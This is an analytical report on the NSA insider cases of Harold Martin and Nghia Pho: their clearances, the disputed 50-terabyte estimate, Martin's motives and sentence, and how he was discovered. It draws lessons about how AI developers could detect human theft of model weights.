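# Harold Martin and Nghia Pho: bulk removal of NSA secrets and what it implies for detecting theft of AI model weights

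## Background: the NSA, its classified networks and model weights

Harold Martin and Nghia Pho each spent years taking classified material home from the US National Security Agency (NSA). Martin was a contractor at the NSA and other agencies, and Pho was an NSA employee who developed software for its hacking unit. Both men admitted keeping the material illegally, and a federal court in Maryland sent them to prison. Their cases raise the question of whether an organisation would notice someone removing a large amount of secret material. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) have reason to ask the same question, because a thief could take years of their work by copying a few files.

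### The agency and its hacking unit

The NSA says it gathers signals intelligence (foreign communications and other electronic signals) for policymakers and the armed forces, and protects national security systems from intruders. It also says it "enables computer network operations", a term that covers both breaking into computers and defending them.

Tailored Access Operations (TAO) was the part of the agency that broke into foreign computers and built the tools for doing so. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former NSA Employee Sentenced to Over 5 Years in Federal Prison*, TAO carried out operations and collected intelligence from foreign computer systems and networks, and also worked to prevent, detect and respond to unauthorised activity on the defence department's own networks and systems. Pho worked there as a developer and took the unit's secrets home for almost five years.

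### Clearances and compartments

A person can apply for a security clearance only after a federal agency decides that a job requires access to secrets and sponsors them to fill it. Investigators then examine the person's history, and an adjudicator, normally at the sponsoring agency, decides whether they are eligible. The Congressional Research Service's *Security Clearance Process* (2023) explains that contractors go through the same procedure as government employees, except that their company must tell the agency that they need access. In the 2019 fiscal year, about 673,000 contractors and others held Top Secret clearances, compared with 711,000 government employees.

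According to *Personnel Vetting 101 Applicant Toolkit* (Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues, 2026), a person with eligibility must also meet other conditions before seeing classified information. They must hold a post that requires access, need the particular information ("need to know"), sign a nondisclosure agreement and complete any required security briefing. Certain intelligence agencies may also require a polygraph test.

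The government classifies information by the harm that its disclosure could do. Top Secret is the highest of three levels, for information whose release could cause "exceptionally grave damage" to national security. Sensitive Compartmented Information (SCI) is a further restriction, mostly on material about intelligence sources and methods, that limits access to people cleared for the particular programme. The most sensitive documents in both cases were marked TS/SCI, the combination of the two. Martin and Pho both held clearances at that level and were trained to handle the material it covered.

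Vetting continues after a person starts work. Top Secret holders used to be reinvestigated at least every five years, and the government has since been moving to continuous vetting, in which automated record checks flag possible problems as they arise. These checks mainly cover a person's life outside the office, such as debts, arrests and foreign ties. Two of the thirteen official clearance guidelines concern the handling of protected information and the use of computer systems, but an adjudicator can weigh misconduct of that kind, such as copying classified files without permission, only if somebody has already noticed it.

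### Why bulk removal usually means paper or removable media

The US government keeps its classified networks separate from the public internet, with their own machines, connections and encryption. An attacker abroad therefore has no direct route to them, and a careless or disloyal employee cannot e-mail a file to a private address. The separation has never been total, because staff have to move some data across it, for example to bring in new software. Some people therefore have a legitimate reason to use removable media (thumb drives, external disks and optical discs).

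Buildings add a second barrier. The U.S. government's *Government's Brief in Response to Order Dated February 16, 2018* (2018) describes Martin's workplaces as guarded facilities that only people with clearances could enter. Prosecutors also argued that the measures against removing documents were strong evidence of his intent, since nobody could get so much material past them unknowingly. That is a fair point about his state of mind, but in making it prosecutors also acknowledged that he had got the material out despite those measures.

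Someone who wants to take a great deal out of such a place has to carry it out, and the record of both cases fits this. Martin and the government stipulated in his plea agreement (U.S. Department of Justice, 2019) that he stole paper documents and digital files, and that he kept the files on multiple electronic storage media at his house and in his car. Pho also had both hard copies and digital material at home. Martin's agreement fits less neatly in one respect, because it also protects him from further charges over government property found in his electronic communications accounts. It does not state whether any of that property was classified or how it got there.

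### Model weights and exfiltration

A trained AI model consists largely of numbers called weights, which training adjusts step by step until the model does its task well. RAND, a US research organisation, defines them as "the learnable parameters that encode the core capabilities" of a model. They are the product of the developer's investment in data, algorithms and computing power, so a thief who takes them gets what RAND calls "the crown jewels". The thief still needs suitable hardware and software to run the model but does not have to repeat the training. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on protecting weights in the memory of AI chips, notes that a competitor with a stolen copy could reuse it, train it further or sell access to it at negligible marginal cost.

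How large is such a secret? The size of the weights follows from two numbers:

size in bytes = number of parameters × bytes per parameter

A model with a trillion parameters takes up one terabyte if each parameter is stored in one byte, or two terabytes if the developer stores them more precisely, at two bytes each. One terabyte may be a lot of data to send across a network unobserved, but a portable drive that fits in a pocket can hold several times as much.

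Unlike most secrets, weights are also a single, well-defined thing. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) contrasts them with a developer's know-how, which is spread over code, documents, messages and people's memories and can leak in a conversation. A company can gather its weights on secured servers and monitor those servers. The NSA's secrets were scattered too. The documents in Martin's plea agreement include briefings, e-mails, a user's guide and a description of how a communications system was designed, and each was valuable on its own.

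OpenSSF's glossary entry *Exfiltration* (2025) repeats the US standards institute NIST's definition of the term as the "unauthorized transfer of information from a system". This covers carrying out a disk in a coat pocket as well as uploading files to a foreign server. The network matters more for an AI developer than it did in either NSA case, though, because customers reach commercial models over the internet. *CloakLM* adds that companies run their models on rented chips and in shared data centres across many locations, each of which needs a copy of the weights.

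### Three points at which a removal can come to light

"Would anyone notice?" is too loose a question to answer from court records, since organisations can notice at very different times. Three matter here.

An organisation can detect a removal while someone is copying the data or carrying it to the exit. At this stage the evidence comes from the organisation's own computer logs, user-monitoring records and bag searches. Staff who act on it quickly can stop the removal, and if they are too late they may still learn which files were taken.

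The removal can also be discovered later, while the data is in a house, a car or a private account. The organisation's systems may show nothing unusual by then, because the copying is over and the original is still there. Discovery depends more on things the organisation doesn't control, such as a tip, a search or a mistake by the person holding the material. Investigators can still recover the copy, but they have to work out whether it was the only one.

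The last chance to detect a theft comes after the data surfaces elsewhere, for instance when somebody publishes it, an adversary uses it or a rival offers a suspiciously similar product. By then the owner can only limit the damage, and may not know who took the data or when.

Rajesh De, a former general counsel of the NSA, made a similar point the day after Martin's arrest became public. In *After latest NSA breach, does agency do enough to protect classified data?* (Tucker and Abdollah, 2016), he doubted that an agency with so many cleared people could stop every determined employee from taking documents, and said "the real question is how quickly can you detect it".

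Detecting a theft quickly matters even if nobody else ever sees the material. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Government Contractor Sentenced to Nine Years in Federal Prison* records the prosecutors' argument that thefts like Martin's often force the government to treat everything taken as compromised, and so to change or abandon programmes. An AI developer has fewer remedies, because stolen weights keep working for whoever has them, whereas an agency can retire a lost hacking tool and possible victims can learn to block it. An AI company therefore benefits more than the NSA did from detecting a theft during copying, and less from detecting it after the stolen material surfaces.

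### The offence of willful retention

Both men pleaded guilty to willful retention of national defense information, the offence in 18 U.S.C. 793(e). It belongs to a line of legislation that began with the Espionage Act of 1917, and Georgetown Law calls it the charge most commonly brought for unlawful possession of such information. Martin's plea agreement sets out four elements that the government would have had to prove at trial:

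1. The defendant had possession or control of a document containing information relating to the national defence.
2. The defendant had no authorisation to possess it.
3. The defendant kept it and failed to deliver it to a US officer or employee entitled to receive it.
4. The defendant acted willfully.

Some of these terms are narrower than they appear. Courts have commonly required national defense information to be "closely held", which rules out facts that anyone could assemble from public sources. The federal appeals court that covers Maryland also requires that disclosure could damage the United States or help an enemy. A classification stamp is strong but not conclusive evidence that information meets both requirements. Prosecutors in Martin's case said that even a person with a clearance and a need to know is no longer authorised to possess material after taking it off official premises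 without permission.

The court asked the parties whether the fourth element required the government to prove that Martin knew he had each document named in the indictment. Prosecutors said general knowledge of wrongdoing was enough. Otherwise, they argued, a defendant could escape conviction by stealing so much that he could plausibly claim not to know what he had. This was the prosecution's position, not a ruling, and Martin pleaded guilty before a jury could consider it. The argument does show how a law written around individual documents can be hard to apply to bulk removal.

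*Gathering, transmitting or losing defense information*, the section of the U.S. Code that contains 793(e), makes it a crime for someone with unauthorised possession of defence information to willfully pass it to a person not entitled to it or to willfully keep it. Prosecutors who charge retention do not have to show that anyone else saw the material, and the maximum is ten years in prison either way. Delivering defence information to a foreign government is a separate crime under section 794, which allows a life sentence and in some circumstances death. The two guilty pleas therefore establish that secret material left the agencies and was kept outside them, but they leave open whether it reached anyone else.

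### Timeline of the two cases

Most of the dates below come from Martin's plea agreement and from government announcements, including the U.S. Department of Justice's *Maryland Man Pleads Guilty to Willful Retention of National Defense Information*, which covers Pho. The periods in which the two men removed material overlapped by about five years, and both men continued after June 2013, when disclosures by Edward Snowden, another NSA contractor, pushed the agency to tighten its controls.

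| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 1993 | Martin starts work as a contractor for defence and intelligence agencies |
| Late 1990s | Martin begins taking classified material home |
| April 2006 | Pho starts work as a developer in TAO |
| 2010 | Pho begins taking classified material home |
| June 2013 | Newspapers publish the first of Snowden's documents |
| March 2015 | Pho's removals end |
| August 2016 | The Shadow Brokers, an unidentified group, begin publishing stolen NSA hacking tools |
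| 27 August 2016 | Investigators search Martin's home and interview him |
| 5 October 2016 | The Justice Department makes Martin's arrest public |
| 1 December 2017 | Pho pleads guilty |
| 25 September 2018 | Judge George Russell sentences Pho to 66 months in prison |
| 28 March 2019 | Martin pleads guilty |
| 19 July 2019 | Judge Richard Bennett sentences Martin to nine years in prison |

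## What Harold Martin took, and how large the hoard was

Martin admitted taking home classified material from several agencies over roughly two decades, on paper and in digital form. He never admitted to taking the 50 terabytes of it that press accounts usually cite, and by the time he was sentenced, the chief federal prosecutor in Maryland said the estimate had come down significantly.

### A contractor's career

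Martin served in the US Navy from 1988 to 1992 and in its reserve until 2000. The Navy gave him a Secret clearance and raised it to Top Secret in August 1994. According to the facts he agreed with the U.S. Department of Justice in 2019, he worked for at least seven private companies between December 1993 and August 2016, which assigned him to various parts of the defence department and the intelligence agencies. He signed many agreements to protect classified information, and his trainers warned him not to keep it at home or in his car. Investigators later found security training materials in his house, according to the U.S. government's 2018 brief.

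Only his later assignments are publicly known in any detail. From 2009 he worked for Booz Allen Hamilton, the consulting firm that also employed Edward Snowden. CyberScoop's *Former NSA contractor sentenced to 9 years for theft of government info* places him at the NSA from 2012 to 2015, and Nextgov's *Ex-NSA Contractor to Serve 9 Years for Hoarding Classified Information* (2019) says he once worked for TAO, the NSA's hacking unit. He reportedly did support work there, such as setting up accounts, and took no part in operations.

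Booz Allen moved Martin off NSA work in 2015. When agents arrested him, he was working in Alexandria, Virginia, for the Pentagon's Office of Acquisition, Technology and Logistics, which oversaw military equipment purchases. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *NSA suspect is a hoarder. But a leaker?* attributes that detail to two unnamed people briefed on the investigation.

### The twenty charged documents

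In February 2017 a grand jury indicted Martin on twenty counts, one for each of twenty documents. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2017) attributes thirteen of them to the NSA and five to US Cyber Command, the military command for operations in cyberspace, which has its headquarters at Fort Meade alongside the NSA. One more came from the National Reconnaissance Office (NRO), which runs the country's spy satellites, and one from the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA). These nine give an idea of the range:

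| Date on the document | Agency | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| August 1996 | NSA | Weekly summary of defence concerns around the world |
| 2002 | NSA | E-mails and intelligence on extremist activity, identifying targets of collection |
| August 2007 | NRO | Launch of an intelligence satellite and an unacknowledged ground station |
| 2008 | CIA | Sources and methods for collecting foreign intelligence, and one target |
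| March 2014 | NSA | Leadership briefing on the future of one NSA organisation |
| 2014 | NSA | Report on foreign cyber issues, with targeting information |
| June 2016 | Cyber Command | Capabilities and targets of the US military |
| 17 August 2016 | Cyber Command | Capabilities, gaps in capabilities and details of specific operations |
| None given | NSA | Outline of a classified exercise using real NSA and military resources |

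Prosecutors have not explained how they picked these twenty from the rest. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Government's Response to Defendant's Motion for a Detention Hearing* (2016) describes more of the hoard, including personal information about government employees and an operational plan against "a known enemy of the United States". A heading on the plan restricted it to people with an absolute need to know. Prosecutors wrote that Martin had no part in the operation and no reason to have the document. A week later they told the court that the material also included the names of intelligence officers working under cover abroad, as TribLive (2016) reported.

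One of the twenty documents is a user's guide to an intelligence-gathering tool, but none is a hacking tool. Fortune (2017) reported a claim by unnamed officials that Martin had taken more than 75 percent of TAO's hacking tools. Prosecutors did not include that allegation in the indictment, and Martin did not admit it in his plea.

A document's date shows only the earliest day someone could have removed it. Martin may have taken the 1996 summary years after it was written. The grand jury therefore charged that the thefts began at an unknown time "no earlier than" about 1996, and the plea agreement put the start in the late 1990s.

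Martin was still taking documents no more than ten days before agents searched his house on 27 August 2016, because the Cyber Command document is dated 17 August. The Shadow Brokers had already made their first release of NSA hacking tools by 17 August, so the government had strong reason to be looking for a thief.

### Whose systems the latest documents came from

Four of the five Cyber Command documents date from between 23 May and 17 August 2016, the year after Martin left the NSA. The newest dated NSA documents are from 2014, when he still worked there. The charged documents therefore roughly follow his career, and the simplest explanation is that he took the 2016 ones from a defence department system he could use in his Pentagon job. His office, which bought military equipment, would have an obvious use for papers on gaps in military capabilities.

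That is an inference, because the indictment and the plea agreement identify the agency each document belonged to but not the building or computer it came from. The plea agreement adds only that he stole from "his workplaces". He might have kept an account on another agency's network, or a colleague might have sent him copies. Michigan Public (2016) reported that he worked at both the Pentagon and the NSA for Booz Allen, which fits the inference but does not prove it.

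The 2016 documents are poor evidence about the NSA's own defences, because they probably never passed through those defences when Martin took them. The 2014 documents are much better evidence, since they date from the years when Martin worked at the NSA and from after Snowden's disclosures of June 2013, when the agency was tightening its controls.

### The 50-terabyte figure

When the case became public in early October 2016, officials described the size of the hoard only vaguely. Good Morning America reported "many terabytes of information". Anonymous officials cited in the South China Morning Post's *NSA contractor thought to have stolen classified material the old-fashioned way* described several terabytes stored on dozens of computers and other devices.

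The figure of 50 terabytes appeared in a 20 October filing that asked a magistrate to keep Martin in jail. In it, U.S. Department of Justice prosecutors wrote that investigators had seized six full bankers' boxes of paper, and dozens of computers and storage devices containing "conservatively, fifty terabytes of information". They said the authorities still had to review all of this data to determine where it came from and how much of it was classified. They expected much of it to be national defense information.

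The figure was an estimate of all the data on the seized devices, whether or not Martin had stolen it. The volume he copied out of protected systems could have been far smaller. Martin was a doctoral student in information security with many computers at home, and their disks may also have held operating systems, films, university work and multiple backups. The filing does not explain how investigators arrived at the estimate.

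A footnote in the same filing made the number more vivid. It gave one gigabyte as enough space for about 10,000 pages of text and images, and reporters could do the rest:

50,000 gigabytes × 10,000 pages per gigabyte = 500,000,000 pages

The footnote's rate works out at about 100 kilobytes a page, which is reasonable for a scanned or illustrated document. But the figure of 500 million pages describes how much the storage could hold. Nobody had counted the pages, and the conversion doesn't work for software, which isn't divided into pages.

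News reports soon dropped the qualifications. On the day of the filing, Nakashima (2016) wrote in *Government alleges huge theft by NSA contractor* that prosecutors said Martin "took" at least 50 terabytes. A week later, WEIS Radio (2016) described the information he had stolen as the equivalent of an estimated 500 million pages. In February 2017, The Washington Times (2017) said he was accused of stealing "more than a half-billion pages of top-secret documents", although that figure began as an unreviewed estimate of what was on some disks.

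Prosecutors shared the blame with reporters. In the detention filing, they called the data under review "the stolen materials". In their next filing, as quoted by TribLive, they described a "substantial portion" of the 50 terabytes as highly classified, but did not say how large that portion was.

The paper documents show that volume is a poor guide to importance. A bankers' box holds very roughly 2,500 sheets, so six hold about 15,000. At the footnote's rate, those would take up 1.5 gigabytes, or 0.003 percent of the 50 terabytes. Yet in a January 2019 update to the court, prosecutors referred to eight digital documents among the twenty in the indictment, so the other twelve were presumably on paper.

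The main court documents after 2016 omit the 50-terabyte figure. The indictment gives no volume, and the plea agreement refers only to "a vast quantity" of documents and other information, a phrase that Maryland's US Attorney, Robert Hur, repeated when he announced the sentence. In an interview before the hearing, Hur said that the estimate "had been revised significantly downward", in the Associated Press's paraphrase (2019). The article doesn't give a new number or explain what investigators had revised. They might have found less data on the devices than they first thought, or they might have subtracted Martin's own data.

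The government does not appear to have published a replacement figure, so the public does not know how much data Martin removed, what share of it was classified, how many separate documents it contained or how much he took in any one year. All that is known about the digital volume is that it was well under 50 terabytes. It could have been a small fraction of that and still have included everything in the indictment. Many accounts kept the old figure, including CyberScoop's report of the sentencing, which put the hoard at "up to 50 terabytes of classified government documents".

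### How the material left

Court records describe what Martin hoarded in much more detail than how he removed it. The clearest example of a removal is a chain of e-mails marked Top Secret, which agents found in his car. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's detention filing, he appeared to have printed it from an official government account. He then only had to carry a few sheets of paper out of the building. Officials quoted by the South China Morning Post believed he had walked out with other printouts hidden on him.

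Investigators found that Martin first took documents on paper, later used CDs and more recently used thumb drives, the Honolulu Star-Advertiser reported. The seized devices, which included optical discs, thumb drives, external hard drives and computers, are consistent with this. But Martin could have carried files out on a disc and copied them to other devices at home, so a thumb drive at his home doesn't prove that he ever plugged it into a classified computer, and the number of devices may exaggerate the number of removals.

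Martin admitted that he regularly transported the material by car, and agents found marked documents on the back seat and in the trunk. He had no enclosed garage, so he usually parked the car in his driveway with the documents inside. More papers lay in the open in his home office, and the Associated Press mentions a storage shed.

The two sides disagreed about how much skill the thefts took. Prosecutors wrote that Martin, as a trusted insider, had defeated "myriad, expensive controls". His lawyer, James Wyda, told the detention hearing that the method was not sophisticated and suggested that Martin had walked out of the front door. In the plea agreement, Martin accepted a longer recommended sentence for abusing a position of trust and using "a special skill" that helped him commit and conceal the crime. The agreement does not identify the skill, which may have been a way of getting round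 technical restrictions or only a professional's knowledge of which restrictions existed.

Public documents leave out details that a security team would want to know. They don't identify the computers Martin copied from or show whether he was allowed to use removable media on them, whether he used an administrator's account, how many trips he made, or whether a guard ever looked in his bag. Investigators believed that he took much of the material before the NSA tightened its controls in 2013, but no public document gives a more precise amount. It is also unclear whether he carried everything out by hand. He had remote storage accounts and cloud storage apps, and prosecutors argued that he had the knowledge to keep stolen files online, though they did not say that he had done so.

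### Prosecutors and defence lawyers on his motives

Prosecutors never charged Martin with giving secrets to anyone, but in October 2016 they suggested to the magistrate that he might. Their detention filing describes his "extensive use of sophisticated encryption" and software for anonymous browsing that left no trace on the computer running it. In June 2016 he had downloaded material about Russian and other languages, and in July he had watched a video about how the authorities catch people who try to stay anonymous online. Agents also found ten firearms in his home and a loaded handgun in his car. The prosecutors argued that someone who took documents for his own education would have no reason to drive around with them and arm himself like a trafficker.

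Much of this is weak evidence of espionage. Martin had taken government courses in encryption and secure communications, attended hacking conferences and was writing a dissertation in his field, so he would have had encryption tools on his computers even if he had stolen nothing. The guns may have had nothing to do with the documents, and his wife feared he would use them to kill himself.

Martin had written notes about the NSA's classified computer infrastructure and technical operations on the back of the e-mails found in his car. The notes explained the most basic concepts, which an insider would not need to write down for himself, and prosecutors thought he might have meant them for readers outside the intelligence agencies. He could also have been practising an explanation or drafting something for his studies. Prosecutors never publicly identified an intended reader.

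The other is a 2007 letter that he addressed to government colleagues and signed "Hal". He called them clowns, told them that they were "missing most of the basics in security practice", and warned that he would bring them "into the light" if they damaged his future. By then he had been taking classified material home for years. The letter is resentful and close to threatening, but he apparently never sent it, according to News Sniffer's *Case of Former N.S.A. Contractor Escalates as Espionage Act Charges Loom*. Nine years passed before his arrest without any sign that he carried out the threat.

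In a sentencing memorandum obtained by CyberScoop, Martin's lawyers wrote that he began taking documents home because he had convinced himself that it would help him do his job better, and that this became a hoarding disorder over time. Within weeks of his arrest, Elizabeth Martin, an ex-wife who had not seen him since 2009, had told reporters that he was always working, with piles of books and papers everywhere, and called him "a bit of a hoarder". Her account gives some support to the lawyers' claim because it describes a habit from well before he had any reason to prepare a defence.

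The emptywheel blog post *Hal Martin Sentencing Leaves All Questions Unanswered* relays what Martin's wife at the time of the sentencing told CBS: he had recognised his illness before the arrest but feared losing his clearance and his job if he sought treatment. If she was right, the clearance system gave him a reason to hide a dangerous compulsion.

At the sentencing, the prosecutor Zachary Myers rejected the hoarding diagnosis, saying, "This is not a case of hoarding, this is stealing." He described the files as "logical" and "repetitive" rather than disorganised, and Judge Richard Bennett agreed that Martin seemed well organised for a hoarder. The blog emptywheel found this hard to reconcile with descriptions of the chaos in Martin's house. Both descriptions could be accurate, since Martin could have kept tidy folders on his disks and heaps of paper in his office. Tidy files also do not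 show why he took them, because a collector and a spy would both want to be able to find things.

In their January 2019 update, prosecutors told the court they had found no evidence that anyone had opened any of the eight digital documents in the indictment on the seized computers. This favours the defence, because people who steal information to use it normally read it. But the detention filing also describes Martin trying to run operating systems that would leave no forensic trace. If he succeeded, he could have read the files without investigators being able to tell.

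Compulsive accumulation explains more of the public evidence than espionage does. It accounts for the length of time involved, the mixture of subjects, the unread files and the absence of any known recipient, but it doesn't explain the notes very well. The court didn't have to decide between the two explanations, because Martin's motive was not an element of the offence he admitted.

### The plea and the sentence

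Martin pleaded guilty on 28 March 2019 to the first of the twenty counts, and prosecutors agreed to drop the other nineteen. He was therefore convicted of keeping only one document, the NSA leadership briefing of March 2014, although he also admitted having the rest. His lawyers called his actions "the product of mental illness. Not treason", in a statement quoted by CyberScoop's *Ex-NSA contractor pleads guilty to vast classified data leak*.

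Martin's plea agreement with the U.S. Department of Justice fixed his sentence at nine years in prison and three of supervised release. If Judge Bennett rejected those terms, Martin could withdraw his plea. The two sides also agreed on how the federal sentencing guidelines applied. They started at offence level 29 because the material was TS/SCI, added two levels for abuse of trust and special skill, and subtracted two because he accepted responsibility. The resulting level of 29 meant 87 to 108 months for a defendant with no criminal record, so the agreed nine years (108 months) was at the top of the range.

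Bennett imposed the agreed sentence on 19 July 2019, with credit for the nearly three years Martin had already spent in custody. Hur called the sentence "one of the longest ever imposed in this type of case" in the U.S. Department of Justice's announcement. Martin read a long and sometimes cryptic apology in which he admitted that his methods had been "wrong, illegal and highly questionable". He left prison in May 2024.

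By the sentencing, the two sides largely agreed about what had happened to the material. Hur told the Associated Press there was no evidence that Martin had ever transmitted classified information to anyone. According to the German broadcaster DW, Judge Bennett acknowledged there was no evidence that Martin had intended to, but added that "people's lives were potentially in danger". Prosecutors never linked Martin to the Shadow Brokers, despite suggestive Twitter messages sent shortly before the group's first release.

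These statements followed almost three years of investigation by people who had access to his devices and accounts and a strong incentive to find a recipient. They deserve more weight than the suspicions in the detention filing, which prosecutors wrote less than two months after the arrest. But they do not rule out an undiscovered copy, or a stranger who looked inside an unlocked car.

Outsiders are unlikely to learn much more from the case. Because Martin pleaded guilty, prosecutors did not have to present their forensic findings at a trial. Under the plea agreement, he also gave up his right to request records of the investigation under the Freedom of Information Act and had to return almost all the evidence the government had shown his lawyers. Any money he makes from telling his story goes to the United States.

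## How Martin was discovered

The FBI found Martin's hoard while it was looking for whoever had stolen the hacking tools that the Shadow Brokers put online in August 2016. Two odd Twitter messages, which a Russian company reportedly passed on, drew agents to him. There is no public sign that records of his copying, which had gone on for nearly twenty years, led anyone to him.

The strongest evidence is the U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland's *Memorandum Opinion* (2018), in which Judge Bennett ruled on Martin's attempts to exclude evidence from his trial. Bennett summarised what FBI agent Jeremy Bucalo had sworn to a magistrate when applying for search warrants. Most of the rest comes from reporter Kim Zetter's January 2019 Politico article, which relied on anonymous sources. The dates below that depend on those sources come from Tom's Guide's *Kaspersky Helped NSA Catch Spyware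 Leaker (Report)*, a detailed summary of her article.

| Date in 2016 | Event | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 13 August | The account @HAL_999999999 asks for a meeting, and the Shadow Brokers' release follows | Court opinion for the messages and their order; anonymous sources for the date and the recipient |
| 16 August | A Kaspersky researcher sees the messages and replies, and the sender blocks him | Anonymous sources |
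| 18 August | The account writes to a second Kaspersky researcher | Anonymous sources |
| 22 August | A Kaspersky employee sends Martin's name to a contact at the NSA | Anonymous sources |
| 25 August | A magistrate issues a warrant for the Twitter account | Court opinion |
| 27 August | Agents search Martin's home and car and question him | Court opinion |

### The messages and the release

Bucalo told the magistrate that @HAL_999999999 had asked for a meeting and written "shelf life, three weeks". The public version of the opinion omits the recipient's name and gives no date for the messages. Bennett wrote only that Martin sent them "just hours before" somebody advertised and posted what seemed to be stolen government property on several websites.

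Press accounts are more precise, but they disagree on the date. Tom's Guide dates the first two messages to 13 August, half an hour before the Shadow Brokers began their auction. Techzine, working from the same Politico article, gives 15 August. Engadget's *Untangling the NSA's latest alleged embarrassment* (2016) reports that the auction page was online for two days before the security researcher Mikko Hypponen tweeted about it, so the accounts probably differ because some date the release to when the files went up and others to when people heard about them. The earlier date is probably right, since the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Security breach, spilled secrets have shaken NSA to its core* also puts the group's first announcement on 13 August.

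The accounts that say "half an hour" and those that say "hours" may also be consistent, because the group posted its material in several places and each account may be measuring to a different posting. In every version, Martin wrote before the public could have known that a release was coming, which is why the messages looked so incriminating.

### Kaspersky's reported tip

Zetter's sources identified the recipient as Kaspersky Lab, the Moscow antivirus company that had exposed many of the NSA's hacking operations in 2015. She described the messages in an interview with the Russian state outlet Sputnik News, *Kaspersky Spotted Leak NSA Missed as Spy Agency Lacks 'Good Handle'* (2019). In the first, the sender wrote as though the two sides had already been talking and proposed a conversation with "Yevgeny" present, presumably the company's founder, Eugene Kaspersky. The researcher didn't follow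 the account, so Twitter put the messages in a separate folder, where he found them three days later. When he asked for an encryption key and an e-mail address, the sender blocked him.

The sender then told a second researcher that he was "still considering it". Asked what he meant, he answered "what we are all fighting for" and brought up a Jason Bourne film and *Inception*. By this time the Shadow Brokers were in the news. Kaspersky's staff stopped replying and searched for the username. They found it on a personal advertisement with a photograph and a location, and they also found Martin's LinkedIn profile. They sent the NSA his name, his location and screenshots of the messages.

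The researchers knew nothing about the documents in Martin's house. He had not offered them anything or mentioned having anything, but the timing of what he wrote alarmed them. If he had written the same words a month earlier, they might well have taken him for a crank.

The account of Kaspersky's tip rests on unnamed sources. Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Kaspersky tip led to NSA arrest* attributes it to two people familiar with the matter, and Politico also relied on two unnamed people, possibly the same two. The story made Kaspersky look good at a time when the US government had banned its software from federal computers. According to SecurityWeek's *Blacklisted Kaspersky Tipped NSA on Security Breach*, both the company and the NSA declined to comment. When the U.S. Department of Justice announced Martin's sentence, it thanked the NSA for its help but did not explain how he had come under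 suspicion. Abdollah and Tucker (2019), in *Mystery of NSA leak lingers as stolen document case winds up*, still called it unclear how he had come to the FBI's attention.

Even so, the account fits the court record well. Bucalo's affidavit quotes the same phrase about shelf life and mentions a public social networking profile whose picture matched Martin's photograph in Maryland's motor vehicle records. The first warrant came three days after the reported tip. Long before Zetter's article, Newser had reported that officials noticed Martin because of something he had posted online. Kaspersky's role is therefore probable, though no official has confirmed it.

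Some journalists initially guessed at a different recipient. The Daily Beast reported that Martin had tried to contact the Shadow Brokers themselves. Emptywheel's *Hal Martin Manages to Obtain a Better Legal Outcome than Reality Winner* gives the best rebuttal, which is that the group opened its Twitter account only after posting its first files, so it had no account to receive Martin's messages when he sent them.

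### The warrants, the search and the interview

To get the Twitter warrant, Bucalo had to show a "fair probability" that the account held evidence of a crime. He named the crime as theft of government property, meaning the material that had just appeared online. He relied on the timing of the messages and on Martin's past access, as a contractor, to the kind of information the Shadow Brokers had posted.

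The application to search Martin's home, car and person repeated all of this and added that someone had created the account with an e-mail address associated with Martin and had repeatedly used it from an internet address assigned to his house. The application also contained a passage that the public cannot read. It may describe another lead, perhaps one from inside the government, so the public record doesn't prove that the Twitter messages were all the FBI had. But Bennett found the Twitter evidence sufficient to justify both warrants.

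Agents moved quickly. Investigators who took "shelf life" as a deadline three weeks from 13 August had reason to fear another release before 3 September. On the afternoon of 27 August, nine armed SWAT officers approached Martin outside his house, put him on the ground and handcuffed him. They set off a stun device inside the front door while state troopers blocked the street. Emptywheel suggests that the FBI panicked because it misread the messages and thought it had to stop Martin before he published more files. The speed and force fit that reading, but would also fit a sober decision about a suspect who might destroy evidence.

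Three agents then led about four hours of questioning without telling Martin that he had the right to remain silent and to have a lawyer. He admitted taking classified documents and data home and explained in detail how he had done it. Bennett ruled that the jury could not hear these statements. The agents had told Martin that he was free to leave, but Bennett found that nobody in Martin's position would have believed them.

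Martin's lawyers also asked Bennett to exclude what agents had found in the searches, and he refused. He accepted that the messages "could have had any number of innocuous meanings in another setting", but held that the magistrate had a substantial basis for suspicion in this one. He added that the evidence would be admissible even if the magistrate had been wrong, because the agents had relied on the warrants in good faith. The ruling did exclude Martin's own explanation, and Bennett did not repeat it in his opinion, so the government has a description of Martin's methods that outsiders have never seen.

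### Was Martin the Shadow Brokers' source?

Before the search, government analysts had concluded that several leaks of Top Secret material had not come from Snowden, so at least one other leaker was still at large. According to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser, agents thought Martin might be that person when they found him. Officials later said that his files included much of what the Shadow Brokers had.

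That overlap is weaker evidence than it sounds, because other people with access to TAO's tools could have taken the same files. Rajesh De, the former NSA general counsel, warned that it was risky to conclude that someone who had taken information had also revealed it. Fortune (2016) reported on 22 September, when Martin had been in custody for almost a month, that the officials leading the inquiry discounted the idea of a leaker like Snowden.

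The Shadow Brokers also released more files on 28 August, the day after the search, and continued for months while Martin was in jail. He almost certainly wasn't running the group's accounts from there. But someone who had already copied his files could have kept publishing them, so the later releases don't rule him out as an unwitting source. Investigators looked into whether anyone had broken into his home computers, which had minimal protection.

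Two other facts weaken that theory, though neither refutes it. According to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser, none of the files the Shadow Brokers had leaked by November 2017 dated from after 2013. Martin was still taking documents in 2016, so a thief who copied his whole collection that summer should have had newer material to publish. An earlier break-in would fit the dates better. The security company Symantec also found that a group tied to the Chinese government had been using some of the tools at least a year before April 2017, when the Shadow Brokers made their largest release, according to CyberScoop. Some tools had therefore reached outsiders before Martin sent his messages, by a route that may have had nothing to do with him.

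The timing of the messages remains unexplained. One theory is that the Shadow Brokers hijacked Martin's Twitter account to expose an NSA worker as they began leaking. Zetter raised the possibility in her interview, and emptywheel thought that the account's weak login protection would have made hijacking it easy. The internet address in the affidavit shows that someone used the account from Martin's home, but it doesn't prove who wrote the messages. Remarks by Martin's lawyer, James Wyda, count against the theory. At the sentencing, he denied that Martin had intended any transaction, which would be an odd defence if somebody else had written the messages. Bennett raised the timing with prosecutors at the same hearing. They agreed that it was part of the facts but declined to discuss it further.

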